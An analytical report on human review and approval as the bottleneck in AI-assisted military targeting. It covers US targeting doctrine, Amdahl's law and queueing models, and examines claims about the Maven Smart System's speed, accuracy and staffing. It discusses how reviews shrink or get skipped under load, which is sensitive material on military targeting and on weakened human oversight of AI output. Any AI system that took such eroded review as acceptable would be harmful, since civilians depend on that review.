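# Human Review and Approval as a Limit on AI-Assisted Military Planning and Targeting

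## How a military staff plans operations and approves strikes

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, match them to weapons and draft plans. A person usually has to check the result and approve it before anyone fires or moves. The check takes time and trained people, so it may limit how much a headquarters gains from faster software. Most of the work that the software speeds up follows procedures that armed forces settled decades ago.

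### Commander, staff and subordinates

A headquarters is the organisation through which a commander directs a force. The commander makes the decisions, and the staff of officers and specialists prepares them and passes on the orders. An intelligence officer, for example, may tell the commander that a bridge matters but cannot send a battalion to take it.

A US joint headquarters, which directs forces from several services, divides its work among numbered directorates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, assigns intelligence to the J-2, operations to the J-3, supply to the J-4 and long-range planning to the J-5. The J-9 advises on the protection of civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the directives that state when and how troops may use force. An executive officer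 coordinates the staff sections in a battalion or brigade, and a chief of staff does so in larger formations, according to USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*.

A joint force commander gives orders to a few component commanders, typically one each for air, land, sea and special operations forces. They give orders to their own subordinates, and so on down to a company or an aircrew. Each layer has its own headquarters. The layers exist because one person or headquarters can effectively direct only a limited number of subordinates, units or machines, known as the span of control. *Staff Positions* (2014) includes the desired span of control among the factors that shape a staff, along with more mundane ones such as the need to work around the clock. Layers let one general direct a very large force while talking to a handful of people, but orders have to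 travel down through several headquarters, and some requests for approval have to travel up through them.

### From mission to order

Suppose a joint task force must keep a port open while enemy rockets repeatedly hit the docks. Planning normally begins when an order arrives from a higher headquarters, according to the US Army's field manual *FM 3-0* (2022), and it continues during the operation. The staff keeps revising the plan through fragmentary orders, which change only part of an earlier order.

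An older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, divides the process into seven steps, and joint headquarters follow a similar sequence. The staff receives the mission and analyses it to establish what the force must achieve, with what troops, and by when. Next it develops courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission, for the commander to choose from. For the port, one might be to seize the hills from which the rockets come, and another to attack the rocket supply from the air. The staff analyses each option, usually by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses, and then compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order that tells each subordinate commander what to do. The staff also sends out warning orders along the way so that units can start preparing before the plan is complete.

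Several people have to check a plan carefully before it becomes an order. The logistics officer checks whether the fuel will last, and the operations officer checks whether two brigades need the same road on the same night. Review here means the human check of a proposed target or plan for accuracy, lawfulness and feasibility. Even before AI arrived, staffs did not always do this well. The Army wrote its handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* to reverse bad trends seen in training exercises. In it, the Army stresses that the process requires the commander's involvement and takes time to master.

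### The law that an attack must satisfy

Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, run through everything that follows. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, restates them:

- **Distinction:** attackers must always distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
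- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck that carries soldiers on Monday may carry families on Thursday, so a check can be out of date by the time of the strike. The ICRC also insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and be accountable for that decision, although machines may do some of the technical work. The ICRC has a stake in that reading because it campaigns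 for new treaty limits on autonomous weapons, but the existing treaty language does assign some of these duties to people, namely "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

### One target, from detection to assessment

The commander at the port has chosen to attack the rocket supply from the air. The next step is the targeting cycle, the repeated sequence of finding, identifying, selecting, approving and striking targets and assessing the result. US doctrine divides the cycle into six phases, some of which may overlap.

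The commander first states the objective and issues guidance on which kinds of target take priority, what the force may do to them, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf.

In the next step, target development, intelligence analysts study the rocket force as a system of workshops, trucks, launch sites and crews. Drone footage shows trucks arriving by night at an old fish cannery on the edge of a town, and intercepted calls suggest that men assemble rockets inside. The analysts gather the evidence in a target folder and judge whether the building is really the workshop or a reopened cannery. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* provides for a second opinion through a step called vetting, in which the national intelligence agencies check the quality of the intelligence behind the folder. Validation then settles whether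 the cannery still matters to the rocket supply and whether a strike on it would comply with the law of war. The staff lawyer advises during validation, and the legal question needs particular care because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a presumption in case of doubt that a normally civilian building is civilian. If the cannery passes, the air component nominates it, and the staff ranks it with all the other nominations in a single list for the joint force commander.

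In the third phase, specialists work out which weapons could destroy the cannery. A large bomb would make success more likely, while a smaller one would spare more of the houses across the road. For each option, they estimate the chance of success and, where civilians are a concern, the likely harm to them. Because that harm depends on the weapon, the two are considered together. Software can help estimate both the chance of success and the harm, but it cannot settle whether the harm would be excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) treats that as a commander's reasoned judgement and warns that tools that turn it into a number may displace the reasoning.

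In the fourth phase, the commander approves all or part of the list. Here the commander is the approval authority, the person entitled to order or permit a given strike or plan, though a different officer may hold that role for other targets. The air component's staff assigns aircraft and writes the mission into the air tasking order, which sets out all air missions for a 24-hour period.

The squadron that receives the order plans the flight in detail and checks the coordinates and fuse settings again. For a planned mission like this one, the authority to engage normally passes to the aircrew, who must still follow the rules of engagement. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage and recommend another strike if the cannery still works.

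Officers may still have to judge whether a target is valid after a strike has been approved. War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State* describes one such case, recounted by a Marine who served as a task force's targeting officer in Iraq. Higher headquarters had approved a strike on a house where the Islamic State stored weapons, on condition that the task force watch the site first, because civilians used the road in front. As two aircraft were about to start their final approach, four men walked into the house. The officer relaying instructions to the pilots called to ask whether the men were armed and whether the target was still valid. The targeting officer could see no weapons on the blurred video, but judged from earlier intelligence that the house was still a valid target. The aircraft bombed it a few minutes later. The targeting officer stands by that assessment but admits to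 not knowing for certain that the four men were fighters.

### Planned targets and sudden ones

The cannery is a deliberate target because the staff knew about it early enough to schedule a strike. The U.S. Air Force plans such strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) breaks down the 72-hour version. Guidance takes 12 hours, developing targets 24, choosing weapons and aircraft 30, and writing the air tasking order 6. Some stages overlap, and the finished order goes out 12 hours before the first missions. Since a new cycle starts every day, about five orders are in progress at once, from one still in outline to one whose results analysts are assessing.

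These timelines date from the Vietnam War, and commanders have chafed at them. By one eyewitness account, General Tommy Franks grew repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when strikes on about two dozen known targets suddenly became urgent but still had to wait three or four days.

Other targets appear, or become important, too late for the schedule. A launcher might roll out of a barn, for example, and be gone in twenty minutes. Staffs handle such targets through dynamic targeting, which has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" the launcher is to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The "target" step includes most of the work that took days for the cannery. The operations staff checks the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimates the civilian harm, picks a weapon and obtains approval. The Air Force warns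 that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has to satisfy so many requirements, and advises staffs to run parts of it alongside the others. This doctrine is based on experience and gives no timings, but it suggests that checking and approving already took up much of the time before anyone added AI.

Aircraft, as well as people, are in short supply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that air forces hold back only a few aircraft for sudden targets. A staff that could approve strikes on fifty launchers in an afternoon would still have to find the aircraft or other weapons to carry them out.

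### Software that advises and weapons that choose

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data, flags targets or proposes plans, and leaves the decision to a person. The US military's main system of this kind for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. In the cannery case, such a system might spot the trucks in the footage, suggest an aircraft and draft the order.

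Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of missile. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with some of the guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC also notes that a weapon that receives its target from decision-support software is not autonomous as long as a human decision-maker stands between the software and the weapon.

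A system has a human in the loop if it does nothing until a person acts or approves, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a supervising person stops it. Strikes that staffs plan with decision-support software normally have a human in the loop. Most autonomous weapons in use today have a human on the loop, because an operator watches them in real time and can intervene. If the person is too slow, a strike with a human in the loop is delayed and the target may escape, whereas a weapon with a human on the loop fires before the person can stop it.

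Many people regard decision support as safer than autonomous weapons because a person decides. Dorsey challenges the assumption that software errors matter little because a human will catch them, and argues that recent wars show a risk of such systems partly or wholly replacing people in selecting and nominating targets. Much of the evidence for this comes from press reports about Gaza and does not establish how often reviewers miss mistakes. Diplomats have given decision support less attention than autonomous weapons, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends that states consider whether it needs separate international talks.

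Military leaders promise both speed and human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could cut work that takes hours or even days to seconds. The Marine officer in Iraq had spent months finding out which of more than a hundred bunkers the Islamic State was using, and believed that AI would have cut the job to weeks. Part of the work was watching hours of drone video that at least two other people had already watched. But every target package still went to a higher headquarters for approval, and somebody still had to answer the telephone when four men walked into a house. Speeding up the early steps with software could let the staff direct more operations, or it could leave more work waiting for the people who check it.

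## Why speeding up some steps moves the delay to others

Faster software can help a headquarters in two ways. It can shorten the total time one target takes from detection to approval, and it can raise throughput, the number of targets or plans that pass through the whole process in a given time. A process can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The air tasking cycle takes three days to process any one target, yet Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that it routinely handles hundreds of targets per cycle. The step with the least capacity, called the bottleneck, limits the throughput of the whole process.

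### A chain of five steps

Suppose the headquarters defending the port hunts rocket launchers in five steps, with one team on each. The times are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Software then makes the first three steps ten times faster, while the lawyers and the commander work at the same speed as before.

| Step | Minutes per target, before | Minutes per target, after | Targets per hour, before | Targets per hour, after |
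|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Identification | 30 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Weapon matching | 20 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Approval | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole chain | 140 | 41 | 1 | 3 |

Processing one launcher now takes 41 minutes instead of 140. Review and approval still take 30 minutes, but their share of the total has risen from 21% to 73%, so an officer who looked only at the percentages might wrongly conclude that the lawyers had become slower.

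Computer designers met this arithmetic in the 1960s, and it now goes by the name of Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. In the launcher chain p is 110/140, or 0.79, and s is 10, so the whole chain runs 3.4 times faster. Even if the software took no time, the chain would run only 4.7 times faster, because the 30 minutes of human work would remain. Making the software another ten times faster would save about ten minutes per launcher, about the same as halving the review time.

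The law is named after Gene Amdahl of IBM, who was arguing against computers built from many processors working side by side. Amdahl (1967) observed that housekeeping took up about 40% of a computer's instructions and seemed to have to run in sequence, so effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved almost as much. The overall gain is even smaller when the faster stage was only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to chip design. If a stage that takes a fifth of the time runs twenty times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of only 1.235.

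Approval was the main delay in some air campaigns long before AI could speed up the other steps. In the Kosovo war of 1999, more than a dozen countries had a vote on what to bomb, and fixed targets took an average of 14 days to approve, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*. Even if software had made every other step instant, crews would still have waited an average of two weeks for approval. The article also describes a strike that took 19 minutes, partly because the forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets, already had authority to release strikes on tanks on the ridge where the target was.

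Amdahl's law adds up steps that follow one another, but steps in a headquarters can overlap. A lawyer can start on the folder while specialists are still choosing the weapon. Headquarters also lose time between steps, in what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* calls the "seams". A folder may sit in an inbox for an hour before a ten-minute task begins. Software that passes the folder on automatically could save some of this time, which the table leaves out, so the real gain may be larger than the formula suggests.

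The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. Some computer scientists objected that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, and that the sequential part often hardly grows with the problem. This objection applies less to targeting, where every extra target normally needs its own review. A staff can still benefit by having the software compare a hundred possible launchers and sending only the best few to the lawyers.

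### The slowest step sets the output

Before the software arrived, the port headquarters could process one launcher an hour, because detection took an hour. Detection now yields ten an hour, but review can handle only three, so review has become the bottleneck and the headquarters processes three an hour. That is still three times as many with the same five teams, but most of the acceleration contributes nothing to the gain. Detecting three times faster and identifying one and a half times faster would have been enough to reach three an hour.

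*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves a general version of this effect, with cybersecurity teams in mind, whose work follows a similar chain from alert to response. Output rises only if the slowest step gets faster or, if several steps tie for slowest, only if all of them do. If some steps must stay with people at their old pace, output can never exceed the capacity of the slowest of those steps, however good the software becomes. That limit rises if software helps people with the review itself. The proofs are sound, but they don't show how often real organisations work this way, and the model leaves out queues and rework.

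Contrary to a common claim about false alarms, Phetmanee argues that giving reviewers many more candidates does not by itself reduce the number of good targets that come out. If one candidate in five is wrong, three reviews an hour yield 2.4 good targets, whether ten candidates are waiting or a thousand. Output falls only if the share of good candidates drops as volume rises, which could easily happen when a staff tells its software to flag weaker evidence. If two in five are wrong, the same three reviews yield 1.8 good targets.

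To use all ten detections an hour, the port headquarters would need four review teams and two approvers. Real volumes can be higher. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. If each target had needed a fresh 20-minute review, the work would have kept about fourteen such teams busy around the clock. Once a headquarters has enough reviewers, the shortage may move outside it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the Army's faster artillery targeting will soon leave the guns without ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

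Commercial software development offers some measurements, because AI now writes code faster than people can easily check it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on developers' work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes into their products, while review time rose by 91%. Review could not have been a hard limit if the number of merged changes nearly doubled, although the paper presents this as a case of an unchanged bottleneck. Either the reviewers had time to spare or they looked less closely. The number of bugs rose by 9%, which is consistent with less careful review.

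### Why queues form before capacity runs out

The table treats every review as if it took exactly 20 minutes and every case as if it arrived just when the last one left. In reality a reviewer who has enough capacity on average still has idle mornings and frantic afternoons, and cannot save up the idle time. The simplest model of such a queue gives

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

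where the time includes both the wait and the review. Take a reviewer who can handle three cases an hour. At two arrivals an hour, a case takes one hour on average, 40 minutes of waiting and then 20 of review. At 2.7 arrivals an hour it takes 3.3 hours, and three of those are waiting. Arrivals have gone up by 35% and the delay has more than tripled, although the reviewer still has nothing to do for a tenth of the time.

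At three arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit. If the port's single review team receives ten launchers an hour, the queue grows by seven every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 56 launchers are waiting, and the last in line will wait almost 19 hours.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate. It also assumes that many reviews are short and a few are long, and that review times do not depend on how many cases are waiting. Finally, it assumes that a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and never tires, and that every case stays in the queue until it is reviewed.

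Combat breaks all of these. One drone flight over a launch area might produce fifteen candidates at once and then nothing for an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, who model human review of AI output, use a more general formula that shows why such irregularity matters:

mean wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

The share of time that the reviewer is busy is u, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean, a measure of how much they vary. At 2.7 cases an hour, u is 0.9, so the first factor is 9. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, c² would be zero and the average wait would be 90 minutes instead of three hours. A few very long reviews lengthen the average wait, and so do bursts of arrivals.

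Reviewing urgent launchers first makes other cases wait longer, so an acceptable average may hide some very long waits. Fatigue can add more delay than one might expect. If a tired reviewer slows from 3 cases an hour to 2.8 while 2.7 an hour keep arriving, the simple formula puts the average time from arrival to decision at ten hours instead of 3.3. The queue also shortens when launchers drive away before they are reviewed, but the staff has then lost those targets.

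### Four outlets for excess work

Reviewers keep up only if the number of cases needing review each hour stays below the number of reviewers divided by the hours each case takes. When more cases arrive, a headquarters can let the excess wait or drop out, add reviewers, shorten each review, or review fewer cases individually. For the port, with ten launchers an hour and one team, the options are to lose seven of the ten, add three teams, cut each review to less than six minutes, or individually review fewer than three in ten.

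Waiting matters little when the target is a bridge, but a launcher may soon drive away. Delay also creates work, because after a nine-hour wait someone has to find and identify the launcher again. Dropping cases may do little harm if the staff drops the least important ones, but when the list is long, the software is likely to do the ranking. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that whatever the software filters out disappears before a commander has weighed it against anything else. Reviewers have a chance to reject a bad recommendation, but not to notice a better target that the software left off the list.

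Adding reviewers shortens delays more than intuition suggests. With 2.7 cases an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue cuts the average time per case from 3.3 hours to about 25 minutes. Each reviewer is then idle more than half the time, which is hard to defend to anyone who bought the software to save staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect pressure against adding staff, because leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate how many people and how much time the judgement calls still need. Lawyers and intelligence analysts also take years to train. Extra people raise output only if they divide the cases among themselves. The governments in the Kosovo war all voted on the same targets, so each additional government was another possible source of delay.

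Shortening reviews is tempting because it requires no extra people. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each further minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before, in which case trimming a short review lets through many more errors than trimming a long one. They also find that reviewers have good reason to check less as the queue grows, even if they are neither lazy nor overly trusting, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. A shorter review can be just as good if the software has already laid out the evidence and the nearby protected sites, but then the time saved comes from better preparation rather than the pressure of the queue.

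Missed errors can also return as extra work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, a task takes 60 minutes by hand and an average of 51 with AI, including the time spent fixing missed errors. Yet using AI produces longer queues unless the workload would keep a manual team busy at least about three quarters of the time, because a few cases go badly wrong and hold up everything behind them. AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking and later repairs take less human time than doing the job by hand. Unlike a wrongly paid insurance claim, a strike on the wrong house cannot be corrected later, so this part of the model fits targeting less well than insurance work.

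The same model covers the remaining way to relieve the queue, which is to let some cases through without individual review. A reviewer glances at each case, estimates the risk of an error and examines only those above a threshold. The threshold rises with congestion and falls as the harm from a missed error increases. In Bartolucci and Vivo's worked example, making risky cases more common lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from a risk of about 11% to about 33%. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful cases through unexamined just when such cases are more common. A staff that gives heavy weight to civilian deaths would keep its threshold lower, but delay is also harmful in war, because the launcher still in the queue may be about to fire on the docks.

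An organisation can make these choices in advance instead of leaving them to whoever is on shift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for civilian AI systems, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When work exceeds that limit, the organisation slows the system down, pauses low-priority tasks or brings in more people. The framework also lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leaves the rest to people. That could relieve military staff of some routine work, such as moving a surveillance drone, but it helps little with lethal strikes because they can't be reversed.

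When work is produced faster, it can wait longer for review and also skip review more often. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports newer Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Median time in review was 441.5% higher in the periods when organisations used AI most than when they used it least, and the number of changes merged without any review was 31.3% higher. These are a vendor's figures, and other things may have changed between the two periods. In public open-source projects, unreviewed work seems to have become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But for 40% of the AI-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had asked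 the AI for them. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 22%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

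## What targeting software does and how many people it replaces

The best-known evidence that software lets a small staff do the work of a large one comes from Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* reported that roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System in an exercise, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold saving in labour, but judging it requires knowing which jobs the software takes over and who is included in each headcount.

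### From data feed to damage assessment

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project began with image-recognition software. The Maven Smart System is the screen where soldiers see and act on the results. Google chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested, and Palantir took on the work. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so it mostly shows the system working well.

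The version of the system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The data can include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) also lists readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts. Many of these sources use their own formats. Before the system existed, analysts might consult several unconnected machines and carry printouts from one to another.

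Image recognition software then searches the pictures. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Developers train the software on labelled pictures of military objects. When it detects a similar object, it draws a yellow box around the object on the analyst's screen.

Early versions of the software worked poorly. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson described the first trials, in Somalia. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. It also marked nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After much adjustment, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Changes of scenery caused trouble again in Ukraine in 2022, when the software had to handle tanks and snow. Manson said in *Inside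 the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans collected new images and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

The detection appears on one map with data from the other sources, so an analyst can see whether radar or an intercepted call supports what the camera shows. The analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward and concludes that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it cites no measurement of how many wrong labels people catch. Confirming that the object is a launcher also does not establish that the force may lawfully attack it.

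A user turns the point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay based on product demonstrations and training material. The launcher then moves left to right through columns on the screen, one for each stage, like a task on an office project board. The software ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, and the system either sends the package to another officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on the user. After the strike, the same screen shows drone footage of the result, and the system stores the damage assessment.

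Manson counted six points at which people took part in the decision cycle that the developers were working with in 2023 and 2024. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

### What language models added

The system began using large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, in late 2024. The first was Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can upload documents and ask the model about them in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

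Sources disagree about how much language models matter. Artificial Bureaucracy treats the language model as a late addition of little importance because other software finds the targets and matches them to weapons. Manson agrees that language models do not find the targets, but reports that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's image recognition, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar increase, from about 1,000 targets a day before language models to 5,000 with them.

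Those are the most recent public figures on speed. Five thousand targets a day is about 208 an hour, but the figures are hard to interpret because "processing" a target might mean summarising reports about it or reviewing it thoroughly. Manson also warns that the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check. If that is right, some of the fivefold gain has come from less thorough review.

### Twenty people against two thousand

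Probasco's study examines how the Army developed the software so quickly. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the researchers interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors who had worked on the system. They also watched one development exercise in June 2023. Most of the interviewees knew the system well, and many had a stake in its success. The staffing comparison is two sentences long and has no footnote. It doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of strikes that hit the right target.

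The 20 people worked in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps commander judged the developers by how efficient the targeting became. That was sensible, but it encouraged everyone to improve the parts of targeting that were easy to time in an exercise.

Probasco's number for 2003, "more than two thousand", is odder. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the invasion, describes the cell that handled urgent targets as a "25-person team". If 25 was the strength of one shift, the whole cell might have been two or three times larger, still far fewer than 2,000. Probasco's number probably refers to the entire Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters in which the cell worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003),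 a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people there. Probasco does not give a source, so this is an inference, but the wording fits a cell supported by a large headquarters.

| | Urgent-targets cell, 2003 | Whole air operations centre, 2003 | 18th Airborne Corps cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 1,966 | About 20 |
| Work | Urgent targets across Iraq | The whole air campaign, including refuelling, airspace and rescue | Finding targets and directing fire at them |
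| Setting | War | War | Simulations and live fire at practice targets |
| Output | 156 missions in 30 days, plus 686 against other mobile targets with the same tools | 41,404 flights in 30 days | Not stated |

Comparing only the two cells gives a saving of five people. This understates the saving, because the 2003 cell relied on the rest of the centre. Orban notes that it worked with the other planners there before any attack was approved. But most of the 1,966 people at the centre also had other work, such as keeping more than a thousand aircraft fuelled and out of each other's way. The number who worked on urgent targets in 2003 is between 25 and 1,966, and nobody seems to have published it.

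The count of 20 has the same problem. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and their engineers worked alongside the soldiers in the exercises. Probasco does not say whether the 20 included lawyers, or the officers at other headquarters who would have had to approve a real strike. Thousands of analysts also prepare target lists long before anyone fires, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A corps that uses their files benefits from a large staff, as the 2003 cell did.

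The 2003 cell also used software. One of its officers showed Orban how a few clicks brought up satellite photographs, maps, lists of airborne aircraft and inventories of weapons. Another said the cell had got support to special forces teams within two to three minutes. The comparison with the exercise is therefore between new software and older software, and between a corps hitting practice targets and an air headquarters hunting for missiles and Iraqi leaders in an area about 500 miles by 700.

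Some of the gain also comes from better access to data. Probasco writes that without the system, the Army teams that coordinate fire cannot easily get images from military and commercial satellites. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about other military uses. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, which is often kept in slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. Developing the software was less of a problem. A headquarters might save a good part of the labour by connecting its data, even without image recognition.

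Artificial Bureaucracy accepts the numbers of people but objects to using 2003 as a standard of good targeting. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none killed the intended person. In the Air Force summary, 102 of the 156 missions against the most urgent targets were against suspected weapons of mass destruction, and investigators later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq. Matching the 2003 cell's speed is an achievement, but it is little evidence that the targets were the right ones.

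Probasco reported only that a small team had matched an older benchmark in exercises, but later accounts claim much more. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance, according to Breaking Defense. Newcastle University (2026) says AI reduced a team of 2,000 to 20, which wrongly implies that the corps once employed the other 1,980. Tech Brew recasts the 2,000 as intelligence analysts and applies the ratio to the 2026 war against Iran.

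### One officer's speed and the software's accuracy

A more modest estimate is probably more informative about the people who decide. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a blog essay by benvanroo, says a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, an estimate that comes from Bloomberg's reporting on the corps in 2024. At that rate, each target takes 45 seconds instead of two minutes, which is about 2.7 times as fast.

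One person's estimate is weak evidence, and the targets in the two cases may have differed. It also doesn't show what the officer used to do in the 75 seconds the software saved. Cutting time spent opening files and copying coordinates wouldn't harm the decision, but cutting time spent looking for reasons to say no would make it worse. Still, 2.7 is the closest thing to a public figure for how much the software speeds up the person who has to decide, and it is far below 100.

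Bloomberg's 2024 reporting also contained the best-known figures on accuracy. In tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. The training images showed mostly deserts, and the software did worse in other landscapes. The percentages do not distinguish between a tank the software missed and a tractor it labelled as a tank, although reviewers normally get a chance to correct only the wrong label.

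CSIS reports that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment, and the retraining in Ukraine shows how quickly developers can correct a particular weakness. But CSIS gives no newer error rate, and the programme is so secretive that a review in Lawfare calls it hard to fathom how Manson learned so much about it. Without error rates for the exercises, outsiders cannot tell whether the 20 people matched the quality of the 2003 work or only its pace.

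### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hope the system will let a unit make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, which Whitworth was still calling a "vision" in 2025. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that a single commander making every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people who divided them up and did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision. It treats both numbers as a sign of how little thought each target would get.

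The 72 seconds are less extreme than they look, because the targeting officer needed only 45 seconds with the software. At that officer's pace, 13 people could reach the goal, compared with 34 without the software. But all 13 would have to be able and authorized to make decisions, and a real cell also needs people to watch the feeds and talk to the gun crews.

The goal also counts dismissed targets as decisions. Say a team of 20 rejects 900 of the 1,000 candidates at ten seconds each, because they are obviously tractors or have already driven away. That takes two and a half of the team's 20 working hours and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. If the team rejects only 500 at the same speed, the other 500 get little more than two minutes each. The Army's goal doesn't specify what share of candidates should be rejected, so a team could meet it with either fairly careful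 or very hasty work.

Dismissals help the approval authority less. A commander who must personally approve 100 strikes in that hour has 36 seconds for each, or about seven seconds each if there are 500.

### Which labour the software saved

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer in 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, estimated that analysts spent 80% of their time on mundane tasks. Both figures are rough guesses from men who were promoting the software. If all 2,000 people in 2003 had been doing targeting work, and software had then done all the data gathering, the analysis would still have needed 60 people by Cukor's estimate and 400 by Shanahan's. To get down to 20, the remaining people would also have to analyse the data at least three times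 faster, or many of the 2,000 would have to have been doing other work. The second explanation fits the records from 2003 better.

The software still saves labor in collecting data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2026 that the work had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Using one map and one workflow removes most of that manual work. Matching a target to a weapon also takes less work when software has already looked up which aircraft are near and how much fuel they have left. There is good reason to believe that a staff with the system needs far fewer people for these jobs, even if the ratio of 20 to 2,000 is wrong.

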